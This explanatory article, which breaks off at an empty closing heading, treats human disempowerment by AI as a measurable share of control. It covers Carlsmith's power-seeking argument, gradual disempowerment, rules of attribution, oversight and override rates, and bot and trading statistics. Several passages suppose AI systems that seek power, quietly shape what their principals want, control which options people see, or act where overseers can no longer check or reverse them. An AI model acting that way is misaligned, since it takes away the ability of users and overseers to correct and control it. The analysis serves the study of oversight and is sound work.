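# Measuring human disempowerment by AI as a declining share of control

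## What a share of control is and why it was proposed

Human disempowerment by AI is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over deciding and acting. A share of control treats disempowerment as a quantity by measuring the fraction of resources, decisions or influence that humans direct in a given domain, such as an economy, a parliament or an army. Researchers who study the risks of AI have mostly treated it as an event, a takeover that either happens or does not. The share ranges from 0, where humans direct nothing in the domain, to 1, where they direct everything. Most of the interest is in the values between, which represent a partial loss of control.

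### Takeover as a yes-or-no event

The best-known all-or-nothing concept is the decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since a dominant agent perhaps has to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wiped out humanity and itself would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, which is a weakness in a concept that people use to gauge danger.

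Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, dropped the requirement of a single winner. In Carlsmith's argument, AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". One system might do this, or thousands of competing systems might. Carlsmith compares this to the 
position of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

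Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before it:

- People can build, and afford to build, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power, by 2070 (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and still look attractive to deploy (40%).
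- Some of them do more than $1 trillion of damage in seeking power (65%).
- Their power-seeking ends in the permanent disempowerment of roughly everyone (40%).
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic cut in how good humanity's future could realistically be (95%).

The product is about 5%. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.)

The probabilities of the first four premises multiply to 13.5%. The fifth premise divides that into 5.4% for worlds where roughly everyone permanently loses power, and 8.1% for worlds where AI systems have done at least a trillion dollars of damage but people keep or recover at least some power. On Carlsmith's original figures, the partial outcome was therefore more likely, yet the argument does not distinguish worlds in that group where people have completely fixed the problem from those where they may have lost half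 the economy.

Carlsmith noticed the gap. A short passage headed "Sharing power" describes compromises in which people cannot dislodge the AI systems, or are unwilling to do what that would take, and the two end up sharing power. The passage leaves these scenarios largely unanalysed. Carlsmith guessed that things would already be dire by then, because systems with long-term goals that had sought power without being stopped would have reason and opportunity to seek more.

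The yes-or-no concept still has advantages. Forecasters can put a probability on an event and argue about it with each other, but it is much less clear what a probability of "somewhat disempowered" would mean. Carlsmith also defines the event as permanent, and a share measured at a single point in time cannot show whether a loss is permanent.

Suppose an economy spends $100 trillion a year, and AI systems decide how to spend $40 trillion of it, including what to buy, whom to hire, and which factories to build. Courts still sit, elections still take place, and people could probably take the spending back if they tried. No AI has a decisive strategic advantage, and humanity has not permanently lost its power. Someone who asks only whether a takeover has happened would get the answer "no" at $2 trillion, at $40 trillion, and possibly at $80 trillion.

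### The formula

A simple ratio separates these cases:

*s* = *H* / (*H* + *A* + *U*)

*H* is the amount that humans direct, *A* is the amount that AI systems direct, and *U* is the amount that no one directs. All three must be measured in the same unit, such as dollars spent or contracts awarded, and together they make up the whole domain. Assigning organisations to these categories requires a convention. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human as long as human agents are a central part of them, so an ordinary company's spending belongs to *H*.

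*U* is the least obvious of the three. Suppose every landlord in a city lets a program set the rent, and each program responds to what the others charge. Rents may settle at a level that no landlord chose and no program was built to reach. Or suppose a tax agency runs on software so tangled that officials no longer dare to change the rules in it. In both cases people have lost control, but it would be odd to say that an AI has gained it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes the general case, in which AI systems spread into so many settings that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape. Bales counts this as disempowerment but sets it aside to concentrate on takeover.

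The table puts invented numbers on the difference, for a domain of 100 units. Its last column leaves *U* out.

| Situation | *H* | *A* | *U* | *s* | *H* / (*H* + *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| AI systems direct more | 55 | 40 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| More goes undirected | 55 | 5 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| AI systems then pick up part of what was undirected | 55 | 30 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

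In the third row, people have lost 35 units and AI systems have gained nothing. The full formula captures the whole loss, falling from 0.90 to 0.55. A ratio that counts only humans and AI falls from 0.95 to 0.92, which would suggest that little had changed. In the fourth row, AI systems direct six times as much as at the start, but people have lost nothing further since the third row, because the AI systems took over things that people no longer controlled. Tracking only *A* would wrongly suggest a new loss.

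*U* also means that the human share was below 1 before computers existed, since no one directs a bank run or the drift of a language. A fall in *s* therefore has to be calculated from an earlier measured level, not from an imagined time when humans controlled everything.

The formula helps organise the discussion, but *s* is not an established statistic that one can look up for the world economy. To calculate it, a researcher would first have to choose a rule of attribution, which states when something counts as human-directed (legal title, say, or the power to reverse a decision), and different rules can give very different values for the same economy. The researcher would also need a common unit, and there is no natural way to add a dollar to a vote. Bales raises this problem for the claim that power is zero-sum, because saying that one party's gains cancel another's losses requires a common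 measure, and it is not obvious that the thing lost is the same kind of thing as the thing gained. The formula is still useful because it requires anyone who claims that humans are losing control to specify what they are losing control of, which rule of attribution applies, and who or what is gaining that control, if anyone is.

The share *s* also doesn't measure how people divide control among themselves. Bales mentions a case in which a small group uses AI to seize power from everyone else. If the AI systems obey, and the rule of attribution credits their actions to the people who command them, *s* stays close to 1 throughout the coup, even though nearly all humans lose nearly all the control they had.

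### Where the idea came from

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) made early use of percentages, though not to measure disempowerment. It imagined a world in which people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, control 1%. It then asked whether people could keep their share by copying whatever the AI systems did to gain influence.

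A later essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, starts with humanity holding 100% of the power, defined roughly as "flexible influence over the future" (influence whose holder can decide later what to use it for). The fear about AI is that humanity will end up with about 0%. The essay divides this loss into two stages. People first have to give up some power by mistake and fail to get it back, like an investor who puts money into a Ponzi scheme. The AI systems then have to increase the power they have gained faster than people can increase what they have left.

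The essay illustrates the second stage with money. An investor with $100 loses $50 to a rival firm. The firm then triples its money every year, while the investor doubles what is left. The investor's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 40% after one year, under 12% after five and under 2% after ten, although the remaining $50 has by then grown to more than $51,000. A share can therefore approach zero while the amount it represents grows every year. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one cares about relative or absolute disempowerment.

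Two of the essay's assumptions need scrutiny. The first is that people start with 100% of control, which amounts to setting *U* to zero, so AI systems must gain whatever people lose. The second is that losing half of all power would make the future half as good as it could have been, which the essay says is not an existential catastrophe. That may be correct under the usual definition, but it means that half the value of the future could disappear without counting as the one outcome most of the literature checks for. This is a good reason to want a measure with more than two values.

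Neither piece explains why people would keep giving up power year after year if no AI were trying to seize it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Its core claim is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have a less visible influence, because a system that needs their participation has to keep them willing and able to take part. A government that depends on taxes from wages and an army of citizens has a practical reason to educate people, keep them healthy and avoid enraging them. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, even if the constitution does not change.

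Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add that AI may worsen existing faults by making systems that already serve people poorly more efficient at optimizing for their own targets. They also expect people's loss of influence in one domain to cause losses in others, because economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. This gradual loss could become effectively irreversible. The outcome would then be much the same as in Carlsmith's event, even if no AI system had tried to take power and AI capabilities had never jumped suddenly.

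The word "partly" matters here because pensioners are a counterexample to any stronger version of the claim. Rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they no longer need their labour. A defender of the claim can reply that pensioners vote, that they have working children, and that today's workers expect to grow old themselves, so the protection still depends on people the economy needs. No society has yet had nearly everyone in the pensioner's position, so the claim remains an argument about incentives, with history as suggestive evidence.

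The language of shares has since become common in discussions of this scenario. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the scenario as the default outcome even if developers succeed in making AI systems do what their users want. In that account, people voluntarily hand over more and more power, and AI systems end up with "an ever-increasing share" of real resources. Mowshowitz also thinks it unlikely that humans would survive this for long, a separate claim that needs its own argument because a falling share does not by itself cause deaths. By October 2026 the idea had reached the national news in the United States, where CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

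### Three ways to lose power

"Power" covers several different things, and one number cannot follow all of them. Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment: disenfranchisement, incapacitation and domination.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines it as a matter of degree (it holds "to the extent that" humans lack this influence), so it is the concept that a share most naturally measures. How well the share measures it depends on the domain chosen. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity's share *s* is then close to 1 when measured over Earth, but close to zero when measured over the galaxy, which has at least a hundred billion stars. People in that scenario could live well and govern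 themselves while having no say in events on the largest scale. Bales leaves somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because the answer is hard to separate from how bad one thinks the scenario is.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful. A share is a poor measure of this because it doesn't show whether people have enough. People might have plenty with 1% of an enormous economy, or starve with 95% of a ruined one. A gain for AI systems also doesn't have to be a loss for people. Bales gives the example of a researcher who grows rich from curing cancer, which leaves both the researcher and the patients able to do more. The danger comes from things in limited supply, such as land or easily mined metals, where one party's acquisition can leave less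 for everyone else. A falling human share of those things is at least a warning of incapacitation.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power over someone means, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A ratio cannot show whether power is legitimate, so it cannot fully capture domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The players control few of the decisions, but nobody would say that the coach has disempowered them.

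A share can also miss domination. On the account Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, being able to control someone is enough to dominate them, even if that ability is never used. If AI systems could overrule any human decision but never did, the human share *s* would be 1 when each decision is credited to whoever makes it, but 0 when it is credited to whoever has the final power to reverse it.

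## When an AI's action counts as human-directed

Whether a decision counts as a human's or an AI's also matters when AI systems are entirely obedient. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal, the person or group it acts for, wants. If most AI systems are intent-aligned, almost everything they buy, sign and send will be on somebody's behalf. The human share could then be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whether the formula counts those actions under *H*, for humans, or *A*, for AI systems.

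### Whether an obedient agent extends its principal's will

People already direct most things through other people. A restaurant owner who tells the chef to keep ingredients under $12 a plate does not choose the onions but still controls the kitchen. An AI that buys onions under the same instruction seems to carry out the owner's will in the same way. Counting its purchases in *A* would also, oddly, make people appear to lose control when they hand over dull jobs to free time for decisions they care about.

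Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of lost skills in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because they didn't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. They also don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

The case against calling the AI's actions human-directed is that the owner can lose oversight of them as the job grows. Suppose the owner now has 4,000 restaurants, and the AI negotiates supply contracts in thirty countries, hires other AI agents and revises its plans every hour. The owner reads a monthly summary, which the same AI writes. The food may be excellent and the owner delighted. But if the AI had misread the original instruction, the summary might look the same, and the owner would have no way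 to understand, check or reverse what it had done.

The comparison with employees also leaves out a difference that affects the human share of control. When a chef gradually takes over the kitchen from its owner, control passes from one human to another and *s* does not change, but when an AI takes over, humans as a whole may lose that control. Employees can also refuse orders, so an owner with a human staff needs the cooperation of many people, which is part of the less visible influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe. An owner who uses an obedient AI instead does not need anyone else's cooperation.

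I think the opponents are at least right that an intent-aligned AI's actions aren't necessarily human-directed. Human direction depends on what people could still change, and an AI that is trying to do the right thing can still leave its principal unable to affect the result.

### Four rules of attribution

At least four rules of attribution are in use or easy to defend:

- Legal title credits an action to whoever owns the resources or holds the right to decide about them.
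- Power to reverse credits it to whoever could stop or undo it.
- Choice credits it to whoever picked this option over the others.
- The counterfactual rule credits it to a person if the outcome would have been different had that person wanted something different.

The human share of control can vary widely with the measure used. In a hypothetical household with a budget of $100 a week, a person chooses $40 of purchases. An AI agent spends another $50 under instructions that the person checks every weekend, and anything it buys can be returned. The agent spends the last $10 renewing and switching subscriptions under two-year-old instructions that nobody checks any more. The human share is 100% if it counts all the money the person legally owns, 90% if it counts only the spending the person can reverse, and 40% if it counts only the purchases the person chose.

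Applying the counterfactual rule requires an experiment in which the agent runs again with the same prices but a different brief. A human employee can't repeat a week in this way. Suppose the agent spends $45 of its $50 differently in the second run, while the other $5 still goes to a delivery firm that it uses regardless of the brief. The $45 counts as human-directed because it changed with the brief. Adding the person's own $40 gives $85 of the $100 total, a human share of 85%.

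| Rule | *H* | *A* | *U* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Power to reverse | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Counterfactual | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Choice | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |

The rules also differ on who controls the forgotten $10. Under the choice rule, the agent does, because it still picks the subscriptions. If control means the power to reverse a choice, no one does, because the only person who could cancel the subscriptions has forgotten that they exist. The 90% figure also depends on counting only powers that the person could actually use. The person still has the legal right to cancel, so a rule that counted legal powers would put their share back at 100%.

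Suppose that a few years later the person picks only $10 of purchases, the agent spends $60 under the checked brief, and $30 follows old briefs. The human share is still 100% by title, but it has fallen from 90% to 70% by power to reverse and from 40% to 10% by choice. Anyone who reports a decline therefore has to use the same rule throughout. Switching from title to choice in the original budget would show a 60-point fall even if nobody changed what they did.

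Title is the easiest of the four to measure, because accounts and registers record it, but it will show almost no decline in human control as long as the law does not let AI systems own things. Choice understates human control, because it would count a general who sets the objective of a campaign and leaves the rest to machines as directing almost nothing. Power to reverse comes closest to the fear that people will lose control for good, but an unused power leaves no record, so nobody can be sure people still have it without trying to use it.

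### Tracking and tracing

The debate over autonomous weapons has produced a more demanding standard, "meaningful human control". Campaigners and governments widely agreed that such weapons should stay under it, but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe two competing answers. One scholar held that correct planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures was enough. Others insisted on what amounts to the choice rule, that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

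Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a different route, through the philosophy of free will. They start from a theory on which people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have causes, as long as they have the right kind of rational control. This lets them say that delegating a decision to a machine does not automatically end human responsibility for it. They propose two necessary conditions:

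- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Being "in the loop" is not enough to satisfy either condition. An operator may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, with too little information to do anything else. Or the operator may control one part of the process while the morally important part happens elsewhere. Even someone who affects the outcome may not understand what the machine can do.

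The forgotten $10 in the household budget meets one condition because it traces back to the person who wrote the old brief. It fails the other because it no longer tracks that person's reasons, which may have changed completely in two years. The opposite could happen with a service that other AI systems had assembled and modified over many years. It might respond very well to what people need, even though no human in its history could answer for what it does.

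Tracking resembles the counterfactual rule but concerns reasons rather than wants. A weapon that does not fire on a hospital when an angry soldier tells it to may be tracking human reasons very well while acting against what the nearest human wants. Tracking also includes designers' reasons, so a chatbot that follows its maker's policy against its user's wishes could still be under human control on this account, even though the user controls very little. As with the coup by a small group, the human share of control can be high while most humans have no say.

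### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a president has formal authority over the whole executive branch but controls only a small number of its decisions. Shareholders' weak control over managers is another example.

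Their explanation is information. In the model, a principal and an agent must pick one of several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder. The principal's favourite project would bring a profit of *B*. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, the principal can expect only a fraction α of that, where α measures how closely their interests match. With formal authority in the principal's hands, the principal's expected profit, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is

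*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

A principal who is informed about the projects picks the best one, but an uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent suggests, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps all the formal authority.

The principal gains (1 − α*e*)*B* from being informed, so staying informed is worth less when the agent is more capable and better aligned. If *B* is $100, the gain is $70 when the agent is informed half the time and α is 0.6, but about $6 when the agent is informed 99% of the time and α is 0.95. In the second case, the principal would get about $94 of the possible $100 by approving everything, and so has little reason to keep checking. People can therefore lose real authority through a series of sensible decisions, and benefit from them. The danger is that someone who has stopped checking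 has little chance of noticing if α falls.

Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency weaken a principal's real authority. A principal with too many activities to follow ends up endorsing projects that a better-informed one would reject. Both pressures seem likely to grow as AI agents produce more proposals, faster. In their model, human subordinates also investigate less when they expect to be overruled, which gives the principal a reason to interfere less. AI agents may not respond this way, so a principal may be able to supervise them closely without making them less useful.

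The model also makes the power to reverse more precise. When an agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost, the principal will correct only mistakes that do more harm than the correction costs. Suppose an agent makes three bad purchases, which do $3, $8 and $30 of harm, and returning any one of them costs $10. The principal will return only the third. If the cost of a return rises to $40, perhaps because each purchase is now tied to several contracts, the principal will return none of them, despite having the same rights as before. A measure based on the power to reverse therefore needs a limit on how much reversing may cost.

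An uninformed principal can sometimes protect itself by demanding proof. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the serious options would harm the principal. The principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that its proposal is not the harmful one. This works only if the information is "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it immediately and at no cost. Otherwise the principal has only the agent's word. People might therefore keep some real authority over an AI they could not outthink, provided that it had to supply evidence they could check, such as receipts or test results.

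### Whether overseers decide anything

An obvious way to detect rubber-stamping is to count how often people overrule the AI. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research organisation RAND, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux lists the frequency of overrides among the trends worth measuring, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks an AI has authority over. The interview gives no figures for any of them.

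Even a reliable override rate would be hard to interpret. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model with two serious projects, α is the probability that the principal and the agent prefer the same project. The principal overrides the agent when both are informed and they disagree, which has probability *Ee*(1 − α). The table compares two invented offices.

| | Attentive overseer, well-matched agent | Inattentive overseer, badly matched agent |
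|---|---|---|
| Overseer is informed (*E*) | 80% | 10% |
| Agent is informed (*e*) | 90% | 90% |
| They prefer the same project (α) | 95% | 60% |
| Overseer overrules the agent | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Agent has real authority | 18% | 81% |
| Overseer approves a project that an informed overseer would reject | 0.9% | 32.4% |

Both offices would report that people overruled the agent in 3.6% of decisions, even though the overseer is mostly in charge in one office and the agent is in the other. A low override rate alone cannot show whether the agent is usually right or the overseer is usually not paying attention. A manager could find out by slipping in some proposals known to be bad. The attentive overseer should catch about 80% of them and the inattentive one about 10%.

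*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that workers moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them across the uses of generative AI studied. This shift does not show how well they supervise. The findings come from an MIT project that conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, in health care and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. The researchers also met with representatives of more than 50 companies.

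At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, software drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The investment firm MFS wanted software to draft its proposals to new clients for its staff to correct. An insurer planned for its field agents to spend less time searching manuals and more time reviewing what software found in them.

Suppose a doctor sends one of those drafts unchanged. The choice was the doctor's if they read the draft closely and agreed with every word, but the software probably made the choice if the doctor only skimmed it between appointments. The hospital's records would show the same message under the same name in both cases.

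The answer also depends on which choice one counts. Another company in the study used a language model to sort customers' questions but would not let it write the answers, because the company couldn't predict its output. Instead, an older, rule-based program sent the same fixed answer to everyone who asked the same kind of question. No human chose any individual reply, but people controlled the wording of all of them. The human share by choice is 0 if the unit is a reply, and close to 1 if the unit is the policy that produces the replies.

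Armstrong and Shah's interviews cannot show how often supervisors change an outcome. Many interviewees were managers describing other people's work, and most of the tools produced drafts or answers for a person to use. Companies began to discuss agents, which act on their own, only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah also find that supervisory jobs differ widely. Some consist of tedious checking, while others require people to interpret information and solve problems, and employers have considerable freedom to choose which kind they create.

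Supervision may get worse with time. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports on a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that long reliance on automation may weaken the skills supervisors need. Both would lower *E* in the model. These are predictions, and the size of the effect is still unknown.

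### What people hand over in conversation

The largest body of evidence on individuals comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, and here they looked for a similar process on a smaller scale. They count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

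A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's real values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of three scales:

- Reality distortion: the AI may lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
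- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements over to the AI.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Milder delegation was much more common. The summary's figures for mild, moderate and severe action distortion add up to about 3% of conversations. Rates also depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

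The action category is the most relevant to attribution. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and received complete messages with emojis and instructions about when to send them. Each user decided to send each message, so under the choice rule the action seems to count as the human's. But in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, the study found signs that people had acted against their own values, and those who had sent Claude's drafts later made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

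These figures are rough. A Claude model produced the ratings, and although more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, one level is a wide margin on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, even a few errors could distort their measured rates. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors alone would amount to 0.05% of the total, about two-thirds of the measured rate for reality distortion. The researchers expect their figures for actual disempowerment to be underestimates, because they saw each conversation in isolation and missed everyone who regretted something later and never told Claude.

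Anthropic stresses that the users asked Claude for the verdicts and scripts it supplied, and that most were not passive victims of manipulation. This is close to the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model. But a manager who defers to an expert on steel prices lacks information that the expert has, while someone who asks an AI whether to leave a partner is deferring on a question whose answer depends in large part on their own values.

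### When an AI shapes what its principal wants

All four rules take the principal's wants as given. If an AI can change those wants, it can satisfy every rule while deciding the outcome itself. Suppose an AI gradually persuades its owner to prefer expensive holidays, and the owner then tells it to book one. Three of the rules count the booking as human-directed because the owner holds title to the money, could cancel the booking and made the choice. The counterfactual rule does too, because an owner who had wanted a cheap holiday would have got one.

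Intent alignment offers only partial protection, because it doesn't specify which wants count. An AI that tries to satisfy its principal could encourage wants that are easier to satisfy. It would then do what the principal wants at every moment, even though the principal might have objected to this process a year earlier.

An AI can also exert control less directly, by determining which options people see. Boudreaux calls this agenda control in the RAND interview. The AI casts no vote of its own, but people never learn about the options it leaves out. In the household budget, the person may have chosen everything bought with their own $40, but only from a list of five items that the agent had picked out of two hundred.

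One possible fix is to ask whether people would endorse their wants if they knew where those wants came from. Sharma and colleagues rely on something like this when they treat regret as a sign that an action was not authentic. But people regret being manipulated only after the manipulation has worn off, so this test misses manipulation that lasts. Most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, conversations with signs of such beliefs got more approval than average, while those with signs that people had acted against their own values or made judgements that were not their own got less.

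Approval was also above average for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds. Developers use human preferences to train AI systems, so a system could learn to take over people's judgements because people like it at the time. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour, to select the best. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, which suggests that the training signal does not strongly encourage such behaviour but does not reliably discourage it either.

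The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not say why it rose. People may have grown more comfortable discussing personal matters with an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Another fix is to vary the AI instead of the human. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 shoppers to one of two agents with different leanings, and 60% of one group buy a certain brand, compared with 35% of the other. Then for at least a quarter of the shoppers, whether they bought that brand depended on which agent they had, whatever they believed about their own reasons. If the same were true of the $40 that the person in the household budget picks, at least $10 of it would reflect the agent's leaning, and the human share by choice would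 be at most 30%.

The comparison works only if the assistants differ. If every popular assistant leaned the same way, the two groups would buy the same things and the measured influence would be zero. Researchers would then need a third group that used no assistant. Such people may become hard to find, and their friends, newspapers and shops would still rely on assistants.

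## Why trading volume and web traffic mislead

People most often cite web traffic and financial trading as evidence that machines already run things. Bots now request more web pages than people do, and algorithms handle most of the trading in some large markets. Both statements are true, but they rely on counts of actions, which give an action that moves a billion dollars the same weight as one that moves nothing. The counts also don't show who wanted each action taken.

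### What the web figures count

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors. It carries more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on the company's blog. Cloudflare's public tracker, *Bot vs. Human*, showed bots overtaking people in June 2026, with 57.5% of requests for web pages, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

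A request is a message from a browser or program asking for a page. The tracker counts all non-human traffic as bot traffic, so it groups a search engine's crawler with a password-guessing program and an AI comparing flights. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out that the measure leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email.

Cloudflare also has to guess who is making each request. It scores requests from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), according to its *Bot signals*, and counts any score below 30 as a bot, according to its *Bot classes*. Such detectors miss some bots and mistake some people for bots. Osmonbekov reports that AI agents imitating human browsing often evade them, and that researchers at the University of Bamberg found that detection systems made errors on 7% to 15% of real traffic. Suppose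 a detector misses 20% of bots and mistakes 5% of human requests for bots. A measured bot share of 57.5% would then mean a true share of 70%. If it misses only 5% of bots but mistakes 15% of human requests for bots, the true share would be about 53%.

The security company Imperva (2025) reported that bots made up 51% of all web traffic in 2024. According to IDM's *Bots Overtake Humans*, the data came from the network of Imperva's parent company, Thales, and included 13 trillion malicious requests that the network blocked. Imperva and Cloudflare measured different websites in different years, and Cloudflare counted only requests for pages, while Imperva's figure covers web traffic in general. Both companies sell protection against bots, so their customers' websites may attract more bots than the average site does.

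In Imperva's figures, malicious bots made up 37% of traffic and harmless bots 14%. Most bot traffic was therefore scraping, break-in attempts and fraud, directed by criminals and unscrupulous businesses. Imperva also describes 2024 as the first year "in a decade" in which bots outnumbered people. That implies bots had also been ahead around ten years earlier, long before people had AI agents to shop for them.

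Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of requests from the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Training crawlers copy pages for use in future models, with no user waiting for an answer. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, nevertheless attributed the 2026 crossover to agents. Osmonbekov cites another security firm's finding that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. But training crawlers still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in that firm's data, so agent traffic must have started from a very low level.

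The geography of bot traffic is another reason not to treat it as a measure of control. Bots made 92.8% of the requests from Gibraltar, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026), but that doesn't imply that residents have lost control of a similar share of their affairs. Within Germany and the Netherlands, bot traffic is heaviest in Hesse and North Holland, and PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* links this to the regions' unusual concentration of data centres.

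### What counts as algorithmic trading

Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimated that algorithms account for about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares, 94% in futures on the main share index, and 46% in futures on three-year government bonds. ASIC's proposed rules define a trading algorithm as one that automatically sets "one or more parameters" of an order with little or no human involvement. The parameter could be whether to place the order at all, or only when to place it. Software that only passes orders to an exchange doesn't count.

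European law uses almost the same wording. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, clarifies in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) that software which only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not algorithmic trading, provided that an algorithm doesn't then carry out the trade. A trade therefore counts as human if a computer picks the share and a person types in the order, but as algorithmic if a person picks the share and a computer decides to buy it at 11:04 instead of 11:05. This definition suits a regulator worried about faulty software flooding an exchange with orders, but it is close to the wrong measure of who decides what to own.

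The share of trading done by algorithms can also jump suddenly without investors losing control of the market. ESMA found that European bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until the middle of 2019, but that algorithms accounted for about 80% of it by the third quarter of that year.

Estimates of high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, vary even for a single market in a single month. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) used two methods to measure it in 100 shares from nine countries in May 2013. One method counted all activity by firms that specialise in high-frequency trading. The other counted trading by any firm that changed or cancelled its orders quickly enough, which added the investment banks.

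| High-frequency share of | Specialist firms only | Any sufficiently fast firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

The highest figure is three times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from which firms are included, but more comes from the choice of unit. Fast traders send many orders that never lead to a trade, and their trades are smaller than average. ESMA's *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading* similarly reports that about 70% of derivatives trades at the end of 2019 were non-algorithmic, even though firms that use algorithms had entered most of the orders.

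### One decision to buy 10,000 shares

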